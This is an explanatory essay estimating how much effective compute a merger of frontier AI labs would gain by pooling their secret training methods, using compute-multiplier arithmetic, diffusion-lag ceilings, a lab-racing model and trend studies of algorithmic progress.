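# Pooling AI labs' secret training methods as a gain in effective compute

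## What pooling rival labs' methods would mean

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each has its own chips and its own methods for turning computing power into a capable model, and keeps many of those methods secret. Consolidation means merging several labs' chips, staff and methods into one programme, whether a government forces the merger or the labs agree to it.

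Most discussion of merging AI labs concerns their chips, because chips are easy to count. A merged programme would also hold every member's undisclosed training methods, and nobody has a comparable count of those. The two can still be compared if a method's benefit is expressed as the extra computing power that would have given the same result.

### Training compute, effective compute and compute multipliers

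Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until the network predicts its training data well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). If 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated for Grok 3, the xAI model that was the largest known at the time.

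Two labs can use the same amount of training compute and end up with models of different quality because one has better methods. In *Compute Multipliers* (2023), the machine-learning researcher James Betker defines the compute efficiency of a set of design choices by how much compute it needs to reach a given test loss, the model's error on text it has not seen. A compute multiplier is a discovery that reduces the compute needed at every model size. Betker writes that if a discovery raises efficiency by 20%, the lab might as well have bought 20% more GPUs, the chips used for training.

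A 1.2x multiplier means the old method needed 1.2 times as much compute as the new one, so the new method saves about 17%, not 20%.

Betker thinks a multiplier is usually worth slightly more than the equivalent chips. Chips in a cluster lose time exchanging data, so a cluster that is 20% larger might be only 18% faster. A better method adds no such overhead. He values a 5% multiplier at about $5 million for a company with 4,000 GPUs at $25,000 each, and the company can take the gain as fewer chips, a quicker run or a better model. His public example of efficiency research is Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how much data to use for a given amount of compute. It found that the best amount was far more than the accepted rule, from a 2020 OpenAI paper, recommended. A lab that had discovered this privately would have had a compute multiplier for as long as its rivals followed the old rule.

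Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, measured relative to a fixed earlier set of methods. A run of 10^27 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10^27. The choice of reference is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the ratio between two labs. The pooling gain is the merged programme's efficiency divided by that of the leading lab before the merger, with the number of chips held fixed. A pooling gain of 2 would raise the leader's effective compute as much as doubling its training compute would.

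### What the labs keep secret

No lab publishes a list of its secrets, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts compute multipliers among the company's most valuable ones. Betker declines to give specifics and names only the places to look. From his list, and from what developers have published, the main kinds are these:

- Architecture, the internal layout of the network. A lab might find a layout that sends each word through only a small part of the network, so that a larger network costs little more to train.
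- The optimiser, the rule that turns each error into a correction to the weights. A better rule reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps.
- Data selection and synthetic data. The first might be a filter that throws out web pages from which a model learns little. For the second, a lab can have a model write many solutions to a problem and keep only the correct ones.
- Reinforcement-learning recipes and environments. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and an environment is a task with a way of checking success: a broken program, say, with hidden tests that pass once the model has repaired it.
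- Software for large clusters. This is the code that splits one model across tens of thousands of chips and resumes the run when some of them fail.

Effective compute works well for the first two. A researcher can train two models with equal compute, one with a new optimiser and one without, and compare their test losses. Betker wants every claimed improvement tested this way and expects most to fail.

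The same comparison is harder for data because the result depends on the test. If a lab removes badly written web pages from its training data, the model may get worse at predicting such pages but better at everything a customer would pay for. The change would then count as a loss when tested on general web text and a gain when tested on exam questions.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest method to express as a compute multiplier, because it aims at success on tasks, which the test loss on ordinary text hardly reflects. It can also give a model a skill that the older methods would not have produced with any practical amount of compute, and in that case no multiplier is sensible. Environments can also be expensive because of labour rather than chips. In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, the fictional leading lab pays people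 to record themselves working through long tasks. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the bill at about $4 billion a year for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. A competitor that merged with this lab would get the recordings for nothing, but how much compute they are worth depends entirely on which skill one measures.

Cluster software mainly keeps chips busy, so whether it counts as a compute multiplier depends on how compute is measured. Suppose a lab raises the utilisation of its chips from 40% to 50%. Measured in FLOP, the lab has used 25% more training compute and its methods are no better. Measured in GPUs and days, which Betker treats as another way of thinking about the same thing, it has found a 1.25x multiplier. GPUs and days make more sense as the measure for a merger, since a partner's software would raise the output of chips that the leader already owns. But many published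 estimates of efficiency count FLOP and so leave out secrets of this kind.

Effective compute does not capture some useful knowledge, such as how to run a model efficiently after training and which approaches failed. Berg and Ho point out that a large increase in scale requires time-consuming trial runs to reduce the risk, and they suspect this is part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A merged programme would presumably inherit its members' records of such trials, which would save months of work without raising its effective-compute multiplier.

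### Who proposes consolidation

The best-known prediction that the labs will merge comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of US government AI project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading labs "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). He does not think this requires nationalisation. A joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government might be enough, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. His main reasons are security against Chinese espionage and a proper chain of command. He also wants to bring together the best scientists and every available GPU, but he does not estimate how much the scientists would learn from one another.

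In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, sketches a different project. His "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be a civilian collaboration of many countries and companies. Its members would first build highly secure chips and datacenters, then work together on safety, and only then pool resources to advance capabilities. In that third step, they could combine "previously siloed algorithmic secrets" in a single project. Brundage expects a real gain from this because publications from one company fairly often surprise people at the others, so he argues that the companies' insights must overlap only in part.

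A surprising publication shows that rival labs lacked the idea on the day it came out, but not how much compute the idea was worth or how many unpublished ideas several labs had already found independently. Brundage also recommends limiting the pooling, because if everyone in the collaboration knew every secret, one defector could take them all to a rogue project outside. He suggests trying internal segmentation, with different groups knowing different things, but admits that it might prove unworkable. A merged programme segmented this way would own all the methods but might still be slow to combine them.

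US policy in late 2026 stops well short of pooling labs' methods. The one-page accord that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed in September is voluntary and carries no penalties. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump staffed in October has no budget or statutory authority and only coordinates the government's dealings with companies and other groups, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). On 5 November the Justice Department added a task force against fraud and foreign interference, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and neither body merges any labs.

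### What the chips alone would add

Berg and Ho estimate how large a training run a national project could manage, without recommending or predicting such a project. If the government only brought existing private compute under one organisation, and did not speed up the construction of power plants, the largest project would have 4 to 5 times as much compute as before. They judge this to be worth about a year of scaling. That fits the trend Epoch AI had studied earlier, in which the compute of the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 4 each year. At that pace, a factor of 4 takes twelve months and a factor of 5 takes about fourteen. This gain from pooling compute is the baseline for judging any gain from pooling methods.

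Berg and Ho's larger headline figure assumes that the project also spends the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, or about $244 billion a year). They think it could then complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of trend, with consolidation accounting for roughly one of those years. Their second estimation method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales, gives the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s, drawing 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

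These figures count only raw FLOP. Berg and Ho ask whether there would be enough chips, money and electricity, and they leave training methods out of the calculation. The 4 to 5 times increase is therefore in training compute, and any gain from pooling methods would multiply it.

A factor of 4 to 5 implies that, in July 2025, the largest project held between a fifth and a quarter of the compute to be pooled. If the largest project's share has grown since then, the gain from merging has shrunk. Brundage also expects capabilities to rise by a smaller factor than compute.

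AI 2027 is a useful check because it describes what a merger of American labs would transfer. In the version of the story where the United States slows down, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to the leader, "OpenBrain". OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant compute rises from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5. This is less than Berg and Ho's figure, no doubt partly because only five companies' chips are transferred, and not all of them. Outside researchers also join OpenBrain, but they work on safety. The story does not list the rivals' training methods among OpenBrain's gains.

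Kokotajlo and Lifland do include shared methods in their account of China, where the government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and the best researchers gradually merge into one collective that shares "algorithmic insights, datasets, and compute resources". At first the companies share only ideas, while they finish the work already on their machines. By the end of the year they are also sharing model weights and datacenters. This order makes sense because ideas are the quickest to share.

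One possible explanation for the difference is that OpenBrain has little left to learn from its rivals by the time of the American merger. AI systems do most of its research by then, and the trailing companies are months behind. The Chinese merger comes earlier, among companies that still depend on human researchers. The story doesn't spell this explanation out, and it is a scenario rather than a measurement. Still, it suggests that the value of pooled methods could depend heavily on when the merger happens and how far ahead the leader is.

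### The claim to be tested

The omission matters because, in AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms, including new ideas and paradigms, and the other half to more compute. If methods have improved about as fast as compute has grown, an account of consolidation that covers only chips seems to leave out half of what drives progress. Pooled methods might matter as much as pooled chips, or more.

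Algorithmic progress is the growth in the efficiency of training methods over time, but the gain from pooling depends on how labs' methods differ at one moment. Some of this growth is shared, because all developers learn from papers, from hiring one another's staff and from studying one another's products. A merger can add only what the leader's rivals know and the leader does not. Chips don't overlap in this way, since each chip is in only one company's datacenter.

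How much of the claim holds therefore depends on three further factors. Overlap is the share of one lab's undisclosed improvements that its rivals also have. Stacking is whether improvements keep their separate gains when combined. The diffusion lag is the time between one lab's first use of a method and its rivals' use of it. A short lag would leave little to pool at any given time.

If methods improve as fast as compute, at about 4 times a year, the rivals would together need to hold slightly more than a year's worth of progress that the leader had missed to match the 4- to 5-fold gain from chips. AI 2027 places the leader's competitors 3 to 9 months behind it, which makes that sound unlikely. But a lab can be behind overall and still have found several things the leader never tried, and the discoveries of four or five such labs could add up.

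## How to calculate the gain from combining separate improvements

The gain from pooling depends on which methods rivals have that the leading lab lacks, so it can be large, small or zero even when algorithmic progress is fast.

Suppose five labs each triple the efficiency of their training methods every year. If they publish every discovery immediately, they all have the same methods, and a merger would not make any of them more efficient. If they instead keep everything secret and no two of them ever discover the same thing, each lab is 3 times as efficient after a year, but a programme that combined all five sets of discoveries would be 3^5, or 243, times as efficient as the labs were at the start. That is 81 times the efficiency of any single lab. Both cases are unrealistic, but each lab's efficiency grows 3x a year in both, so someone who tracked only that growth could not tell them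 apart.

The same distinction is central to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which asks whether developers with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute can keep up by using it better. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so only an improvement that one side has and the other lacks can narrow it.

### Adopting the best lab's recipe

In the simplest kind of pooling, "best recipe", the merged programme takes over the complete methods of its most efficient member and runs them on everybody's chips. Nobody has to make one lab's data filter work with another lab's optimiser, so stacking doesn't come into it. The merged programme's effective compute, divided by the leading lab's, is then:

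(all chips ÷ leader's chips) × (best efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency)

The ratio of chips is the gain from pooling chips, and the ratio of efficiencies is the pooling gain.

Suppose lab A has 40% of the chips and an efficiency of 1, while lab B has 20% of the chips and an efficiency of 3. The other labs hold the remaining 40% and have no better methods than B. If all the chips total 100 units, A's effective compute is 40 and B's is 60. After a merger, all 100 units run B's methods and the effective compute is 300.

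The merged lab has 5 times the effective compute B had before. The whole increase comes from chips, because B already had the best methods. The merged lab also has 7.5 times what A had, a factor of 2.5 from chips and a factor of 3 from methods. Whether any of the merger's gain is attributed to methods therefore depends on which lab is the baseline.

B is the right baseline for measuring what a merger adds to the frontier. It has half as many chips as A but more effective compute, so it would train the better model if the two labs stayed separate. Using A as the baseline because it has the most chips would attribute to the merger a threefold gain in methods that B already had.

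If the leader is the lab with the most effective compute, a rival with half the leader's chips can be at most twice as efficient, because otherwise it would be the leader. So under best recipe, the pooling gain can't exceed the leader's chips divided by the chips of the most efficient rival.

Estimated chip counts show how tight this limit is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five labs used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The medians are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), or about 6.13 million in total. Pooling the chips would therefore multiply OpenAI's computing capacity by 3.5, Anthropic's by 5.1 and SpaceXAI's by 10. Berg and Ho's estimate of 4 to 5 times for the largest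 project in the country falls within this range.

If OpenAI led in effective compute, a rival could be at most 2.8 times as efficient, and only if that rival were SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five. That is less than the 3.5-fold gain from chips. The same holds if any of the other four is the leader, so among these labs the gain from methods under best recipe could not exceed the gain from chips. The estimates have wide ranges, though. With OpenAI at the top of its 90% range and SpaceXAI at the bottom, the limit on methods would be 4.0 and the gain from chips 3.0. The figures also include the compute that serves customers, which took about half of OpenAI's total in 2025, and the limit assumes that labs devote similar shares to training. A very small developer with very good methods could also exceed the limit, since a lab with a fiftieth of the leader's chips could be up to fifty times as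 efficient without taking the lead.

### Combining every lab's improvements

Adopting only the best recipe discards whatever the less efficient labs know. A more ambitious kind of pooling, a "union", uses every improvement that any member holds. A short forum post, *A small observation about the AI arms race*, gives the basic argument. If the top labs stop publishing and guard their secrets well, their combined insights might allow much more capable models than any one lab's insights would. If the labs then decided to cooperate shortly before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), capabilities could rise faster than otherwise expected. The post calls this only "sort of plausible" and gives no figure.

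Calculating the gain from pooling requires knowing how many secret improvements exist, how much each multiplies effective compute, and which labs hold which. The gain is the product of the multipliers for all the improvements that the leader lacks and at least one rival holds. If the leader lacks two improvements that rivals hold, each worth 1.3x, the gain is 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69x.

Suppose there are ten secret improvements of 1.3x and five labs, and each lab independently holds each improvement with probability p. An average lab holds 10p of them. The pool holds every improvement that at least one lab has found, and all five labs miss a given one with probability (1 − p)^5. At p = 0.5, an average lab holds five improvements and the pool holds 9.7, so pooling gives the average lab 4.7 more, for a gain of 1.3^4.7, or about 3.4x. At p = 0.8, the average lab lacks only two, and the gain is about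 1.7x.

The leading lab gains less from pooling. It is usually ahead partly because it has found more improvements than the others, so it lacks fewer of those in the pool. If the five labs have equal numbers of chips, the leader is the one with the most improvements, and the pool's gain over it is calculated as follows.

| Chance that a lab holds a given improvement | Improvements in the pool | Held by an average lab | Held by the best-stocked lab | Gain over the average lab | Gain over the best-stocked lab |
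|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5x | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 3.4x | 2.1x |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 1.7x | 1.2x |

Reducing the overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 barely increases the gain from pooling, because when each lab finds fewer improvements, the labs together also miss more, and pooling can't add those. With ten improvements, no value of p raises the gain over the lab that has the most improvements much above 2.6x.

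Pooling would match a 4.5x gain from chips only if the leader lacked at least six 1.3x improvements that its rivals hold, since five give 3.7x and six give 4.8x. At p = 0.5 it lacks about three. For it to lack six, there would need to be about eighteen secrets at p = 0.5, and more than forty at p = 0.8.

A lab that leads because of its chips may have only ordinary methods, in which case the column for the average lab applies. This is one reason we need evidence on how much efficiency differs between labs as well as how fast it grows.

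The assumption that labs make discoveries independently matters more than the value of p. Suppose each lab again holds half of the ten improvements, but every lab holds the same five because those are easy to find and the others are hard. The pool then contains nothing the leader lacks, so the gain is 1x. At the other extreme, suppose each lab has specialised and holds two improvements that no other lab has. The pool has all ten and each lab lacks eight, so the gain is about 8.2x over both the leader and the average lab.

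Real labs probably lie between independence and perfect overlap, since they learn from one another and face the same bottlenecks. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an Epoch AI essay, gives reasons to think that the labs with the most compute also find the most. Testing whether an algorithm still works at scale takes a lot of compute, and rich labs can pay for the best researchers. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came out of OpenAI and Google. If the leader is also the richest lab, it is then missing fewer methods than the independent case suggests. The essay also gives a counterargument, that a lab short of compute has to be frugal and may gamble on risky ideas that a rich lab, with much larger runs to lose, would avoid. Its example is DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another). A merger would be worth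 the most to the leader if its poorer rivals had made several such bets that paid off.

Multiplying the gains also assumes that the improvements stack perfectly. Some can't be combined, since a training run uses one optimiser at a time, and others may overlap, as when two labs' data filters remove mostly the same pages. Either problem lowers the gain from a union, but not the gain from the best recipe, whose parts already work together in one lab.

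### A ceiling from the speed at which discoveries spread

Nobody outside the labs can list their secrets, so the calculation above can't use real inputs. Another method needs only two numbers, the growth rate of efficiency and the time a discovery takes to reach the other labs.

Suppose the efficiency of all labs' methods combined grows by a factor of g each year, and each discovery reaches every lab within T years. The leading lab then has every discovery made at least T years ago and, at worst, none made since. Combined efficiency grows by a factor of g^T in T years, so the combined methods can be at most g^T times as efficient as the leader's.

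If methods improve threefold a year (g = 3), a lag of six months limits the pooling gain to the square root of 3, about 1.7x, and a lag of a year limits it to 3x. A gain of 4.5x would require a lag of about 16 months, or 10 months if methods improved sixfold a year.

| Lag before every lab has a discovery | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 2.0x | 2.4x |
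| 12 months | 3.0x | 4.0x | 6.0x |
| 18 months | 5.2x | 8.0x | 14.7x |
| Lag at which the limit reaches 4.5x | 16 months | 13 months | 10 months |

The true gain should be well below these ceilings, because they assume that the leader found none of the last T years' improvements itself, which is unlikely for a lab in the lead. If it made half of that progress itself, measured on a log scale, the exponent halves. A one-year lag at g = 3 then allows a gain of 1.7x instead of 3x, and reaching 4.5x would require a lag of nearly three years.

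The argument needs four assumptions:

- Every discovery spreads eventually.
- The growth rate measures better methods and nothing else.
- Progress is fairly steady.
- Improvements from different labs stack.

If the last of these fails, the true gain is smaller, so the ceiling still holds. The other three can fail in ways that matter more.

If the lags differ, the average lag can replace T when progress is steady. But methods that never leave their lab have no lag to average, and they accumulate. Suppose a tenth of all progress stays permanently with the labs that discover it, spread evenly over five labs. At g = 3, after five years, the leader would lack permanent secrets worth about 1.55x, in addition to the methods that will reach it later. The accumulation is limited because a secret about one architecture loses its value when everyone moves to another. A low ceiling based on methods that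 outsiders have seen spread is weak evidence about methods that haven't spread. Methods that depend on one lab's internal code or on data it bought are the most likely to stay in that lab.

Some apparent growth in efficiency is really due to larger training runs, and counting it makes the ceiling on the gain from pooling methods too high. A compute multiplier should hold at every model size, but Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Suppose efficiency seems to triple each year, but a factor of 1.5 comes from running the same ideas at a larger scale. The methods themselves then improve only 2x a year, so a one-year lag allows a gain of at most 2x, not 3x. Multiplying a 3x ceiling by the gain from pooling chips would count part of the gain from chips twice. A growth rate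 estimated only from published methods, however, may be too low, which would make the ceiling too low as well.

Steady progress matters because the ceiling depends on how much efficiency grew in the T years just before the merger, not on the long-run average. If one lab makes a 5x discovery and merges with its rivals a month later, the rivals gain 5x from it, even if the usual ceiling for a one-month lag is 1.1x. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 and several labs reproduced within months, may be the closest recent example to a jump of that size. The timing of a merger could therefore matter as much as the typical lag.

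The lag used in the calculation should exclude training time, because a merged programme would still need a new training run before it benefited from its partners' methods. The time between one lab's release of a model and a rival's release of a similar one includes the rival's training run, for which Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length. If the gap between releases is nine months and training takes three, only six months of the delay come from not knowing the method, and the ceiling at g = 3 is 1.7x instead of 2.3x.

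### A single jump and a faster pace

The union and the lag ceiling both describe a one-time jump in efficiency, the pooling gain, which happens when the merged programme first trains with everyone's methods. After that, the programme may improve faster or slower than the old leader would have. If the pooling gain is M, the old leader would have improved g-fold a year, and the merged programme improves h-fold a year, then after t years the merged programme's advantage over the leader on its own is M × (h/g)^t.

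If a merger doubles effective compute at once (M = 2) and effective compute otherwise grows 3x a year (g = 3), the jump is worth about seven and a half months of progress. If the merger also raises the pace to 3.5x a year, the advantage over not merging grows to 3.2x after three years. Even a slowdown to 2.5x a year would erase the advantage in less than four years, and a slowdown to 2x would erase it in about 20 months.

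The main reason to expect a faster pace is that labs repeat one another's work. In the example with ten improvements, five labs at p = 0.5 make 25 discoveries but find only 9.7 distinct improvements, so they find each one about two and a half times. At p = 0.8 they find each one four times. The labs therefore duplicate the most work when their discoveries overlap heavily, which is also when the jump from pooling is small. This duplication may also waste a lot of money, since Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can learn from what the frontier labs do, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. A merged programme could run each experiment once and use the chips for something else.

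But the labs together found nearly every improvement on the list because they made repeated attempts. At p = 0.5, a single attempt at each of the ten improvements finds five. A merged programme that gave each idea to one team would save four-fifths of the effort but might find only half of the improvements. To keep the old rate of discovery, it would have to let several teams try the same idea in different ways, which would preserve much of the duplication. It would save effort mainly in the later stages, when one team has a working result and the others don't need to rediscover it.

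Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, lists several reasons why a single project might be slower than its pooled compute suggests. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might also respond by centralising its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of these effects and says it is unclear how they compare with the gain from pooled compute. It adds that some competition would survive because teams inside one project can race each other. Forethought opposes centralisation mostly because it would concentrate power, rather than because of its effect on speed.

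### When sharing removes the reason to race

Labs may also choose to do less research once they share the results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) calculates how large this effect could be in a mathematical model of three labs. It is the most explicit treatment of how instant sharing would change the labs' incentives.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each lab fixes the share of its compute that it will spend on capability research. Safety research always receives 5%, and customers get the rest. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. Better models also speed up research, making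 it ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of the period.

Capability research risks a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business. The risk grows with the capability of the models and with the speed at which it rises. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the risk, so a lab that takes longer to reach a level of capability knows more about how to control it. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a business worth a fixed amount, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals wins with a probability of 55%.

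A lab in this position asks whether to take one more month. The benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, and Gan calls the reduction in total hazard that a month buys the "value of a month". A racing lab keeps slowing down only as long as this value is above

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the prize to a head start and π the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate appears N times because each lab bears only one Nth of the risk that its own speed adds. The other term is what the lab would take from its N − 1 rivals by arriving sooner. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If the labs had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25%, because no lab could gain on the others and all the risk would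 count.

Gan then supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. No lab can get ahead, and each has a one-third chance of winning the prize whatever it does. Any lab's research advances the shared frontier, so it raises the risk for every lab in the same proportion as it brings forward their arrival. The threshold falls to r, the same as under a common rule. In the baseline calculation, the labs then cut capability research from 50% of their compute to an effective 0.06%. The takeoff takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 6%.

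Any plausible jump from pooling methods is small compared with the 51-month delay in the model. A pooling gain of 2 is worth seven or eight months of progress at g = 3. But the comparison is unfair because the model includes no pooling gain. Gan sets the input to the shared frontier equal to the average of the labs' research, so three labs that pool everything move no faster than one lab working alone with the same share.

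Using the sum instead of the average would restore the gain. Under Gan's equations, three labs that each kept 50% of their compute on research and shared the results would get through the takeoff in about 12 and a half months, compared with 18 when they race separately. They would be slower than when racing only if they cut research to less than a third of its former level. But the labs in the model would cut it much further, because they would still compare the value of a month with the discount rate, arrive at the same total input as before and divide it among the three. The takeoff would again last 69 months, because the labs would choose to use less compute each rather than go faster.

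In the model, labs slow down because research is dangerous and they no longer have to hurry. Economists usually give a different reason, that a firm which must share its inventions can't recover the cost of making them. That reason doesn't apply here because research costs the labs nothing, since the model doesn't count the revenue they could earn by using the compute to serve customers. If safety knowledge did not build up with time, waiting would gain the labs nothing, and they would not slow down whether they were racing or under a common rule. Independent companies that pooled their methods by agreement would also have the usual economic reason to cut back, because each would pay for its own research and share the benefit with the rest. A fully merged programme with one budget would not have this problem.

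The size of the slowdown depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Gan also assumes a value of κ at which racing labs choose to spend half their compute on research. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the shared optimum is to spend 0.72% of compute on research, and the takeoff then lasts about 48 months. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, though for a broader question than the risk during one fast takeoff. At 5%, Gan's figures imply that sharing labs would still halve their research, which would lengthen the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. A pooling gain of 2 would offset most of that slowdown.

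Gan also describes how real sharing falls short of the ideal. A lab that delays publishing its findings keeps a head start during the delay, which restores part of the race. Labs can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

Foreign rivals matter most if American labs merge. A single programme would keep its methods from outsiders and face no domestic competition, so the part of the threshold that comes from American rivals would disappear. But if a government merged the labs to stay ahead of China, as Aschenbrenner proposes, the merged programme would be racing one large opponent. In Gan's baseline, two racing labs use 11% of their compute for research and take about 28 months, which is faster than labs that share everything but slower than three racing labs. If two national programmes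 competed more fiercely than two companies, the merged programme might not slow down at all.

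## Trend estimates of how fast training methods improve

The maximum gain from pooling rises with g, the factor by which methods improve each year. The wider case for pooling assumes that methods add about as much effective compute as chips do. The evidence for both comes from a small group of statistical studies. Most of these put g between 2.5 and 10 at the frontier, while the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, so the assumption roughly holds. But the studies measure the progress of a whole field and can't show which lab had which method.

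### How a trend estimate works

Developers change their methods and their compute at the same time, so a trend study has to separate the two effects statistically. The researcher collects models with a known date, training compute and test score, then estimates how much scores normally improve when compute increases. If later models score higher than expected for their compute, the researcher credits the difference to better methods.

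Suppose ten times as much compute cuts a model's error by 20%, and models from a year later make 10% less error with the same compute. The year's progress then had the same effect as using about 3x as much compute (10^0.47, where 0.47 = ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.8). If tenfold compute cut the error by only 10%, the same progress would be equivalent to 10x as much compute. The estimate depends heavily on the return to compute, which is hard to measure.

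The standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of English text. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's test loss from its size and its training data:

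L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2020 model is therefore treated as if it were larger and trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

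In the preferred version of the formula, better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.4x. Of the roughly 90 versions tried, the ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months.

The language study's estimate agrees with an earlier one for image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Erdil and Besiroglu also worked on the language study, which followed the same approach.

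Erdil and Besiroglu also show why it is risky to skip the formula and track only the compute needed to reach one fixed score. Earlier researchers did this for the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months. But the estimated pace could change about tenfold with an easier or harder target. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so progress looks slow. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so better methods seem to explain all the progress.

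### Estimates since 2024

A single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, so studies of recent models need a scale that covers a wider range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. It puts the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on the same scale, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

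They then assumed that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. They used k to calculate b for every model and measured how fast b rose among the most capable ones. They estimated that k was 0.168 and that b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

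The weak point is k, because only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The original Llama gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

They also estimated k from every model with known compute, which gave 2.7x. That is probably too low, because this method attributes to compute some of the gains from training methods that improved alongside it. A plain regression on compute and date gave 20x. The same dataset therefore supports estimates from 2.7x to 20x, depending on how the gains are divided between compute and training methods, which grew together.

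The 2026 literature has mostly reassessed these figures rather than produced better ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on several of the estimates gives a best guess of 10x a year for pre-training (learning to predict text) and the training that follows it combined. The 80% interval is 2x to 50x, and the researcher suggests that the best guess could easily change.

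Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a lower figure of about 2.5x a year in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that the training time needed to match the pre-training loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and they note that a fuller measure would include what models can do and how the gains vary with scale.

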